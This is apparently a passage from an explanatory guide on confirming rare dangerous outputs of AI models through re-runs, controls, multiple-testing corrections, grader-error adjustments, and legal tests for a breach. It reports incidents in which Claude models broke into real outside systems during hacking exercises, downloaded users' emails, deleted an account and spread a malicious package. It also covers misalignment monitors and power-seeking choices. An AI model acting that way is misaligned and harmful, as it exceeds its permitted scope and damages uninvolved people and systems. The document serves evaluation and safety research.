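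Dangerous behaviour by more capable models isn't always rare. In one incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs of a hacking exercise. The company's name was nearly identical to that of the exercise's fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of one transcript, the model acted against the company in about 69% of re-runs, though in most of those it only read pages or data.

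### Re-running at temperature 0

Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable option, so in theory it gives the same answer every time. Re-running a prompt this way tests only whether the dangerous text is that one answer. A text that appears in 10% of ordinary samples usually isn't, so temperature 0 is a poor setting for reproducing it.

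When Hughes and colleagues repeated their prompts at temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or hardly ever. The average rates changed much less, and ranged from 15.0% to 51.7% across the six models. If a prompt's repeats nearly all have the same outcome, 100 of them provide little more information than one. A team could get 100 harmless answers at temperature 0, apply the rule of three and conclude that the rate is below 3%, when it is 10% at normal settings.

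Temperature also affects how well a model performs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus tested AI agents on 500 programming tasks in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). With one set of tools, an agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature 0. A dangerous act that takes skill could likewise become rarer at a lower temperature. A team should check a find at the temperature used in the original search, and estimate the risk to users at the temperature they get.

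Repeats of the same prompt can differ even at temperature 0. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. In Larsen's experiment, five repeats at temperature 0 gave identical text for 73.4% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B but only 17.6% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

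Larsen also found that, averaged over the four models, the grader's verdict changed at least once in five repeats for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The grader alone caused some of these changes. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, and the grader still gave mixed verdicts on nine of those requests.

Hughes and colleagues saw similar variation in models hosted on company servers. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Erdem (2026) quotes in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, that temperature 0 is not fully deterministic.

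### When the second test differs from the first

The calculations so far assume that the re-runs test the same model under the same conditions, which may not be true on a hosted service. A company can switch a model name to a newer version, change the hidden system prompt in its chat product, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. It may do so because someone reported the dangerous output. If the output then stops appearing, this looks to an outside tester like bad luck or a false flag. Testers can reduce the problem by requesting a fixed model version where the company offers one, and by saving the complete system prompt, tool descriptions and settings with the original output.

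Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If a team tidies up a prompt before re-running it, the new version may therefore produce harmful answers at a very different rate.

The same is true of what an agent's tools return. When Anthropic re-ran the Opus 4.7 transcript, it added a record showing that the target was a long-established business. The model still acted against the company in about 67% of re-runs, almost the same as before. When a tool result instead included a notice that access was not permitted, the share fell to about 23%. An explicit prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. A rebuilt test that includes a warning the original lacked can therefore fail to reproduce a real dangerous output.

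Technical faults can also look like safe behaviour. Erdem had four models attack the same deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each. Claude Sonnet 4 broke into all the services on the server in 61 runs. An earlier draft counted errors in many of the other 39 runs as refusals, but the full logs showed that all 39 had been cut off because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. Erdem also meant to test all the models at a temperature of 0.3, but the software never sent this setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. Both mistakes would have been easy to miss in a summary of the results.

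Long agent runs are especially hard to reproduce because they diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs and found that repeats of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview, the first difference typically came at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word) at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature 0.

In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

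Such differences add up to inconsistent results. With another set of tools, the DeepSWE-preview agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single try. It solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% all five times. An agent may succeed at a dangerous task just as inconsistently, even if it attempts the same thing every time.

Teams often save money by restarting an agent shortly before the crucial moment and letting it take only a few actions. The result then depends on how many actions they allow. For example, Anthropic's research model stopped its attack again in only 5.5% of re-runs, but these covered only the next ten actions. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth. Short replays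 of a dangerous action leave the same uncertainty about what would happen in a full run.

### Forecasting from the highest reproduction rates

A behaviour too rare to reproduce in a test may still occur in use, because a popular model answers far more requests than any tester can send. If a million requests a day each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model will give about one harmful answer a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict such behaviour from a small test. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, which is its reproduction rate, and studies how the highest rate grows as the number of prompts increases.

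The method starts with, say, 1,000 prompts and converts each prompt's rate p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For the ten highest scores, it fits a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The top prompt's share is one in 1,000. Extending the line to a share of one in 100,000 forecasts the highest rate among 100,000 prompts.

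For example, suppose the rate on the line is 0.1% for the top one in 100 prompts and 1% for the top one in 1,000. The value of −ln p then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. A developer whose best prompt among 1,000 in testing worked 1% of the time should therefore expect the highest rate to be about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts and 13% among 100,000.

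The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of a large sample's maximum tends towards one of three standard shapes under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight at the top. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training and the fit to their data. If the tail has another shape, the forecast's error will grow the further it extends. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, so candidates picked out by a search can't serve as the test set.

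Most of the tests used requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The forecasts of the highest rate were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually helpful but sometimes badly wrong. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method, so it is less likely to give false reassurance.

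Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that gained it power, on multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. Their forecasts of the highest probability across system prompts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the most important cases, where no tested system prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than not. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests, and real use can involve far more.

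In most of their experiments on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the model would write one particular sentence or keyword. A team that instead estimates each rate from 100 re-runs will have noisy rates, and the ten highest of 1,000 noisy rates will on average be too high, so the winner's curse would affect the forecast itself. The team can avoid this by re-running the top prompts and using only the new results. Jones and colleagues also tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

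*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, and suggests using direct estimates of individual prompts' rates as inputs to this kind of forecast. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability during the search. They draw prompts from a fixed distribution and set increasingly severe levels of output. If one prompt in ten reaches the first level, and one in ten of the prompts at each level reaches the next, then one in 10,000 reaches the fourth. The search can therefore concentrate on severe outputs and still estimate how rare they are. Their experiments measured only excessively long or repetitive answers, and they warn that the probabilities apply to their artificial distribution of prompts, not to real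 use.

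## Designing the confirmation run

A confirmation run is a fresh test of a fixed set of candidate prompts, under rules the team writes down beforehand. It has a narrower purpose than the search because it checks only whether these prompts produce flagged outputs more often than comparable prompts do.

### Before the first sample

The team first freezes the list of candidates and saves their exact prompts. Every candidate on the list counts in the statistics, including any that later seem unpromising. To prove that nobody has altered the list, the team can publish a hash of the file, a short string that would change if any character in the file did. If the final results cover fewer candidates than the list, someone has probably left out failures.

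The team also fixes the model version and every setting. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable setups. The attack succeeded 85% of the time with one software library's default chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's) and 77% of the time with the template Meta recommends. This fell to 71% when the software stored the model's numbers less precisely, and to 47% without a system message. To catch changes during the run, the team can send a few fixed prompts at the start, middle and end. If the answers change markedly, or the share of flagged controls jumps, the provider may have updated the model or added a filter.

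The plan must describe the grader just as exactly, including its cut-off and how much text it reads. Among the graders that Wan and colleagues compared, one rated harm from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 as a success. Another gave each answer five safety scores out of 10 and counted an average below 5 as a success. HarmBench's classifier read only the first 1,500 characters of an answer, so it would miss anything dangerous after that. A team that picks among such rules after seeing the scores can turn a failure into a success, so a cut-off that appears in the results but not in the plan is a warning sign.

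Choosing a grader can also produce a winner's curse. If a team tries five graders on the same labelled outputs and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that grader was probably lucky, and its measured error rates will be too low. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore tells testers to choose the grader on one set of labelled outputs and measure its error rates on another.

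Finally, the team writes down the number of samples, the decision rule, and what it will do with runs that crash. For example, it can replace every crashed run, but it must not decide case by case after seeing the candidates' results.

### Fresh samples and controls

The output that made a prompt a candidate doesn't count toward the confirmation result. In the design worked out below, a candidate needs 6 flags to pass. If the team added the original output to a candidate with 5, that candidate would pass because of an output the search had picked for looking dangerous. One sign of this mistake is a total of 201 samples instead of the planned 200. Another is a "new" output that matches the old one word for word at an ordinary temperature, which suggests that the software has returned a stored copy.

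Control prompts show how often the grader flags outputs from prompts the search didn't pick. The team draws them at random from the prompts the search tried, matches them to the candidates for subject and length, and runs candidates and controls together in random order. If it runs all the candidates on Monday and all the controls on Friday, a change to the model in between could look like a difference between the prompts. If the controls are much blander than the candidates, almost anything would look dangerous beside them.

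Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why a success rate means little without such a comparison. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time on both unsafe models and acceptably safe ones can't help anyone tell them apart. Kaur also stresses that a measured rate depends on the attack, the scoring rule and the sampling as well as the model, so it can change when the model hasn't.

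The team keeps every log, including those from crashed runs, with the exact text that the model and the grader received. The number of logs should equal the number of planned samples plus any replacements. If it doesn't, someone may have discarded inconvenient runs.

### Eighteen candidates, 200 samples each

Suppose 18 candidates remain after people have read the recorded outputs. The team draws 200 fresh samples from each candidate and 200 from each of 18 control prompts. The grader flags 18 of the 3,600 control outputs, or 0.5%. A candidate that is flagged at the same rate as the controls would get one flag on average, but some will get more by chance.

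| Flags out of 200 | Chance for one candidate no worse than the controls | Chance that at least one of 18 such candidates gets this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8.0% | 78% |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 29% |
| 5 or more | 0.35% | 6% |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 1% |

The middle column gives the p-value. An ordinary test at the 5% level would confirm any candidate with 4 or more flags, and with 18 candidates there would be a 29% chance of at least one false confirmation. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.28% for each. A candidate then needs 6 flags, because 5 narrowly miss this level. Since the threshold must be a whole number of flags, the overall risk is about 1%, well below the permitted 5%.

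The team can't know the control rate in advance, so it should fix the rule for calculating the cut-off rather than the number 6 itself. Even the measured rate is uncertain, since 18 flags in 3,600 samples are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 0.8%. At 0.8%, a candidate would need 7 flags. Alternatively, the team can use Fisher's exact test, which compares the candidate's counts with the control's and allows for chance variation in both. Six flags still pass that test, with a p-value of about 0.1%.

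The chance that a real find passes depends on how often the grader flags its outputs. It is about 94% for a candidate with a true flag rate of 5%, 56% at 3%, 21% at 2% and under 2% at 1%. A pass is strong evidence that a candidate is worse than the controls, because one with a 5% rate is about 1,700 times as likely to pass as one that is no worse. But a candidate with a 2% rate fails 79% of the time, so a failure is only weak evidence against a rarer behaviour. This design can't confirm a prompt that works once in 1,000 tries, because that would take thousands of samples.

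The factor of 1,700 assumes that the grader wrongly flags harmless answers no more often for the candidate prompt than for the control prompts. A search tends to pick prompts that break this assumption, so people still have to read the flagged re-runs.

### Three corrections for many tests

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false confirmation among the candidates. Sture Holm's 1979 method gives the same guarantee and sometimes confirms more of them. It sorts the candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest, compares the first with 5%/18, the second with 5%/17, the third with 5%/16 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

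Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 method limits false positives to an average of 5% of confirmed candidates. It sorts the 18 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1 × 5%/18, the second with 2 × 5%/18, and so on. The last candidate that meets its limit passes, and so does every candidate before it, even one that missed its own limit.

Suppose seven candidates get 14, 11, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 4 flags, and the other eleven get 2 or fewer.

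| Flags | Candidates | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 4 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 5 | 1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 2 or fewer | 11 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The candidate with 5 flags has a p-value of 0.354%, just under Holm's limit of 0.357% (5%/14, because four candidates rank above it). The two candidates with 4 flags each have a p-value of 1.87%, just under Benjamini and Hochberg's limit of 1.94% for seventh place.

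Holm's method suits a run in which a single confirmed candidate could lead to a public accusation or stop a release, since one mistake could do serious harm. Bonferroni's only advantage over Holm's method is that it uses the same cut-off for every candidate. Benjamini and Hochberg's method suits a team that will investigate all the confirmed candidates further, or use them to train a safer model, and can tolerate a few false positives. Its guarantee, unlike those of the other two methods, also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, which may not be the case if many candidates come from one template.

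### Running until something reproduces

If no candidate passes, repeatedly running another 200 samples of each until one does is a second search, and it selects for luck just as the first did.

Checking the results during a run has the same effect. Suppose a tester recalculates the ordinary p-value after every sample and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. One flag in the first ten samples is enough to stop the run. Within 200 samples, this tester would confirm about 11% of candidates that are no worse than the controls, compared with 2% for someone who looks only at the end. With 18 such candidates, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 88%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false confirmation is certain if the tester never gives up.

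Sequential tests allow a team to check the results after every sample and stop early without raising the risk of a false confirmation. In the simplest test that Zhou and colleagues describe, the tester keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each sample, the tester multiplies the total by the probability of the result under the suspected rate, divided by its probability under the control rate. If the suspected rate is 5% and the control rate is 0.5%, each flagged output multiplies the total by 10, and each unflagged output multiplies it by 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955.

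If the candidate is no worse than the controls, the total doesn't grow on average, however long sampling continues, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For 18 candidates and an overall level of 5%, the target is 18/0.05, or 360. A candidate's total reaches 360 if its third flag comes by sample 25, its fourth by sample 75, its fifth by sample 126 or its sixth by sample 177.

With a limit of 200 samples, this test confirms about 92% of candidates with a true flag rate of 5%, compared with 94% for the fixed design. It needs about 90 samples on average to decide on such a candidate. For a candidate no worse than the controls, it nearly always uses all 200, unless the team plans a rule for giving up early. Giving up early can't cause false confirmations, but it makes the test miss more candidates that really are worse than the controls.

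Early stopping also distorts the measured rate, because the test tends to stop just after a chance cluster of flags. A candidate that stops at 3 flags in 25 samples has a measured rate of 12%, although its true rate may be 5%. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes the number of samples was fixed in advance. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals wide enough that there is, say, a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. If the team mainly wants to know the rate, it is simpler to finish all 200 samples.

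In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, an auditor that already knew where a model was weak needed only 15 to 25 observations. Their examples involved frequent mistakes, such as a system for reading clinical notes that was right only 58% of the time in its worst category. A search for rare dangerous behaviour will usually take longer, since the test above can't stop before the third flag.

### From the flag rate to the true rate

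A pass shows that a candidate is worse than the controls. A rate claim also needs an estimate of how often the prompt really produces dangerous output. The formula for the base rate of a whole search also works for a single prompt, with f and t again the grader's false-positive and true-positive rates:

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (t − f)

The epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. The correction is more reliable in the confirmation run than for the whole search, because a good candidate's flag rate is well above f. With 11 flags in 200 samples, f = 0.5% and t = 90%, the corrected rate is (0.055 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005), or about 5.6%.

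The team has to estimate f and t from labelled outputs, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for it. If p is the flag rate in n samples, r the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled harmless and dangerous outputs, then

variance of r ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + r² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

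The three terms in the square brackets come from the limited number of samples, the uncertainty in f and the uncertainty in t. Suppose the team measured f on 600 harmless outputs and t on 50 dangerous ones. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the 95% interval for the candidate runs from about 2.6% to 10.5%. Nearly all of its width comes from having only 200 samples.

With more samples and a lower flag rate, the error rates matter far more. If the grader flags 200 of 20,000 outputs, the corrected rate is 0.56%. If the team knew f and t exactly, the margin of error would be only 0.15 percentage points. Including the uncertainty in f and t raises it to 0.65 points, so the true rate could be zero. The team could reduce that uncertainty by labelling more harmless outputs, but not by drawing more samples. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labelling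 between harmless and dangerous outputs. For the candidate with 11 flags, their variance formula gives a ratio of about four harmless outputs to every dangerous one.

When the flag rate is below f, the correction gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study that compared reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. This is sensible for a single result but makes an average too high. If a team did this for many candidates that never produce anything dangerous, their corrected rates would average about 0.2% instead of zero, because the negative results would no longer offset the positive ones.

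Feng and colleagues build the same error rates into a test. They designed it to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit, but the method can also show that a rate is above one, which is the aim of a confirmation run. They first convert the limit L into a limit on the flag rate, f + (t − f)L, where f is the false-positive rate and t is the true-positive rate. They then add a margin for sampling error and for uncertainty in f and t. For a limit of 2% on the true rate, the converted limit is 2.3%, or 4.6 flags in 200 samples. With the margin added, a single candidate needs at least 9 flags to show that its true rate exceeds 2%. The candidate with 11 flags passes if it is the only one under test.

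If it is one of 18, the same method with a Bonferroni correction gives a cut-off of 11, so it would just pass. But an exact calculation gives 12, so it should fail. The method treats the counts as normally distributed, which Feng and colleagues warn can be inaccurate for rare failures. They also show that a test using a poor grader can be less likely to succeed than a test on the human-labelled outputs alone. In this example, the grader with f = 0.5% meets their condition for being worth using, but a string matcher with f = 30% does not.

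In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate f, t and the true rate together. Their constrained-likelihood method finds the three values that best fit both the human labels and the much larger set of grader verdicts. It restricts f and t to ranges that the human labels make plausible, which keeps a small labelled set from producing absurd values. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. When they also grouped the outputs by the grader's confidence, the reduction reached about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

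The method reduces noise but adds some bias, and if the ranges are wrong, part of that bias can remain however many outputs the grader scores. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, an error in f matters more than an equal error in t. At a true failure rate of 5%, it matters 19 times as much. A team with little time for labelling should therefore spend most of it on harmless outputs.

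None of these methods helps if f and t come from the wrong outputs. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used one grader to judge whether two models' answers to biology questions were correct, rather than dangerous, and found that t − f was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one comparison on these questions favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A grader's error rates can also differ between candidates and controls, or between two versions of a model, so the team should label some outputs from each group before using the correction.

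### A search that passed a frozen test

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search that was put to a test of this kind. The search looked for rewordings that would make the model Qwen3-32B give wrong answers to 241 multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly. A generator produced natural-sounding rewordings, and an automatic check removed those that changed the task. A formula based on the model's internal activity then predicted how likely each remaining rewording was to cause a mistake. The search kept the four rewordings of each question with the highest predicted risk, varied them, and repeated this for three rounds. It scored 25,691 rewordings in all, without using the model's answers to any of them.

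The researchers froze the final choices by hash, along with two low-risk rewordings of each question as controls, before they looked at the answers. The model got 193 of the 964 final choices wrong (20.0%) and 12 of the 482 controls (2.5%). The 95% interval for the difference is 13.5 to 21.7 percentage points, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

The eightfold ratio exaggerates how much the search achieved, because the researchers had picked the controls for their low predicted risk. Rewordings from a published collection had made the same model fail 8.1% of similar questions, which suggests that the search raised the failure rate by a factor of two or three. Before the three rounds of variation, the riskiest rewordings already made the model fail 12.6% of the time, so those rounds added about 7.5 percentage points. The highest predictions were still too high, since rewordings with a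 predicted risk of at least 75% made the model fail 57% of the time.

The study shows that a search can find prompts that really are worse than the controls. But it is an easier case than a search for dangerous behaviour, because an answer key replaced the grader and a failure was only a wrong answer. The formula also used no data on whether a rewording worked, so it couldn't select lucky failures as an ordinary search does.

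Hu and colleagues had also hoped to discover a new type of rewording that reliably causes mistakes. They found no convincing rule before the reveal, so they left that part of the plan empty and declined to name a new type afterwards based on the successes. A team that sees a pattern among its confirmed candidates should likewise treat it as an idea to test in the next run.

### More candidates or more repeats

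A team with 3,600 samples for testing candidates can test many briefly or a few thoroughly. The table shows four ways of dividing the samples, using the Bonferroni correction and a control rate of 0.5%.

| Candidates × samples | Flags needed | Chance of passing at a 5% flag rate | At 2% | Expected passes if all candidates have a 5% rate | If all have a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 × 50 | 4 | 24% | 1.8% | 17 | 1.3 |
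| 36 × 100 | 5 | 56% | 5% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 18 × 200 | 6 | 94% | 21% | 17 | 3.8 |
| 9 × 400 | 7 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 9 | 6.2 |

Testing 36 candidates confirms the most if the behaviour is fairly common, but testing nine is better if it is rare. The last two columns overstate how well the longer lists do, because they assume that the 72nd candidate is as good as the first. In practice, the weaker candidates are more likely to be false flags. Testing a few candidates thoroughly is usually better if the team only needs to show that the model has the problem, but it needs a longer list to find out how many different prompts cause it.

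A team can also work in two stages. It could draw 50 samples from each of 36 candidates, 1,800 in total, keep the six candidates with the most flags, and draw 300 new samples from each of those. The first stage is a search, so its flags don't count in the second. Because they are excluded, the team has to correct for only six tests. A candidate with a 2% flag rate may be cut in the first stage, but if it reaches the second, it has a 56% chance of passing.

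### Confirmation by a second laboratory

A second laboratory can catch mistakes that the first team would repeat. It needs the frozen prompts, the model version, the settings, the grader's full instructions and the decision rule. The attack Beyer and colleagues tested succeeded 85% of the time in one setup and 47% in another, so two laboratories could disagree just because one left out the system message. Before the main run, the two laboratories should exchange the exact text the model receives for a few prompts and compare it character by character.

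After that, the second laboratory should use its own software. If it reuses the first team's software, it will also reproduce any faults, such as the one that gave the model the correct answers in Xu and Chen's experiment. The second laboratory should also score the outputs with both the original grader and one of its own. In a study of more than five million outputs, Beyer and colleagues found that two widely used graders gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for some attacks. With both sets of scores, the laboratories can tell whether a disagreement comes from the model's outputs or from the grading.

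The second laboratory also has to decide how many samples to draw, and the first team's result is a poor guide if a candidate only just passed. Candidates with a true flag rate of 2% pass the 18-candidate test only when they are lucky, and those that pass have an average measured rate of 3.4%. Suppose the second laboratory tests one of them with 200 samples and requires 4 flags. Based on the 3.4% rate, it would expect a 91% chance of success, but the real chance is 57%. It should therefore plan for a rate near the bottom of the first team's confidence interval. The overestimate is much smaller for candidates with a true rate of 5%, since those that pass have an average measured rate of 5.2%.

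## Deciding whether a line was crossed

The people who judge whether a model broke a rule usually didn't run the search. They may work for a regulator or sit on a panel under an agreement that bans certain AI behaviour, and the team whose report they read may want a particular verdict. Before weighing the evidence, they have to work out what someone must prove to show that the model broke the rule.

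### The wording of the ban

Suppose a ban concerns behaviour X, and a team presents a prompt that once produced it. The developer runs the prompt 200 more times and gets 200 harmless answers. How much those answers help the developer depends on how the ban is worded.

| Wording | What would prove a breach | What the 200 harmless answers add |
|---|---|---|
| The model must never do X | One authentic record of the model doing X | Nothing, unless they lead someone to a mistake in the record |
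| No prompt may produce X more than 1% of the time | Fresh samples from a fixed prompt | This prompt's rate is probably below 1.5% |
| X may occur in at most one in a million ordinary conversations | A large random sample of real conversations | Almost nothing |
| The developer must have safeguards that reliably prevent X | How often the safeguards fail under foreseeable misuse | Some support for the developer |
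| The model must not knowingly do X | A record of X, and evidence of what the model had worked out about its situation | Nothing about the original event |

The European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent combines several of these. It took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its main clause, which covers selling or using "an AI system that generates or manipulates" such images. On its own, that clause might mean that a single image is enough to break the ban.

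According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the version that negotiators agreed in May also limited the ban to systems that companies sell to make such images or sell without reasonable safety measures. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the images, taking reasonably foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

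A company's advertising could prove the purpose without any test of the model. But to judge whether safeguards "reliably prevent" the images, a regulator would need to know how often they fail against misuse the company should have foreseen. One image from the 200,000th try of an elaborate attack would be weak evidence of that failure rate. AlgorithmWatch (2026), an organisation that studies automated systems, argued before the ban was final that companies with appropriate safeguards shouldn't be liable when someone else jailbreaks their system. "Reliably prevent" has no numerical threshold, so regulators and courts will probably have to decide how many failures are too many.

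### When one event is enough

An occurrence claim depends on two questions. Is the record authentic, and is what it records truly dangerous?

An authentic record comes from the named model, is complete, and has not been edited. Any actions it includes must also have happened outside the transcript. A developer can look up the request in its server logs. It can also compute how probable each word of the recorded answer was under the model, since a forged answer will often contain words the model would almost never produce. Human readers, including an expert where necessary, judge blind whether the output is dangerous.

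A failed re-run settles neither question, because a real but rare output often fails to reappear. If a failed re-run could disprove that an output occurred, a developer could clear itself by fixing the model before anyone tried again.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, across seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises. Nobody had to reproduce these incidents to know they had happened. Security systems at the package registry PyPI removed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, and by then outside machines had run it. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's live database, downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account.

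The fourth incident shows why a re-run can be irrelevant to whether a line was crossed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into an outsider's machine, used a password from a file it found there to gain administrator access, and read one person's personal information. If someone repaired the fault and ran the exercise again, the model might quit, but it would still have broken into the machine in the original run.

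The victims' silence is also weak evidence that nothing happened. When Anthropic published its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs for that report but missed the fourth incident because the review left out some transcripts from runs with internet access. If a developer tells a panel that it found no other cases, the panel should therefore ask which records the developer searched and how many known cases the search would have caught.

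Anthropic changed its explanation of the same incidents between July and September. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

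A panel enforcing a ban on breaking into outside systems could have ruled in July. If the ban covered only knowing break-ins, the panel would have needed the September experiments and might still have been unsure, because Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning.

An automatic alert is much weaker evidence than these records. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, describes a monitor that reviews what AI agents do and can stop them. A flag from this monitor means that the agent's actions "need review", but does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions. An alert may give a category of concern, but it isn't a transcript, and the alerts together aren't a complete history. OpenAI tells developers to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. Anthropic also found its incidents through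 an automatic search, but its evidence comes from the logs and the affected machines.

### What a rate claim needs

To claim that a prompt produces dangerous outputs at a certain rate, the team needs to fix the prompt first and then draw fresh samples from it. The output that led the team to the prompt can't count toward the rate.

This applies to reassuring events too. In July, Anthropic noted that of the three models then involved, only the most recent stopped once it recognised a real target, and gave this as part of its reason for "cautious optimism". It also warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, as the same model rarely stopped in later re-runs.

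Anthropic's best evidence of how often Mythos 5 behaves harmfully comes from its simulated exercise, where the model took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The 95% interval, about 75% to 87%, applies only to this exercise. Anthropic expects the rate to be higher than a fixed test would give, because the model that simulated the surroundings actively pushed Mythos 5 towards bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create such conditions. Mythos 5 didn't state in any of the harmful runs that it believed both the systems and the people it met were real, which would matter under a ban on knowing attacks.

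### The verdict in the running example

The invented team searched 200,000 outputs and got 1,009 flags. A second, independent grader reduced these to 18 candidates, and human readers judged eight of the recorded outputs dangerous and the other ten harmless. The team put all 18 prompts through the confirmation run, with 200 fresh samples per prompt and a cut-off of six flags.

Four prompts passed. Readers then went through the flagged re-runs without knowing which prompt had produced them.

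| Prompt | Original output, according to readers | Flags in 200 re-runs | Flagged re-runs judged dangerous | Estimated rate of dangerous output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmless | 14 | 0 | No dangerous output found |
| B | Dangerous | 11 | 10 | 5.6% (2.7% to 10%) |
| C | Dangerous | 8 | 7 | 3.9% (1.6% to 7.9%) |
| D | Dangerous | 6 | 5 | 2.8% (0.9% to 6.4%) |

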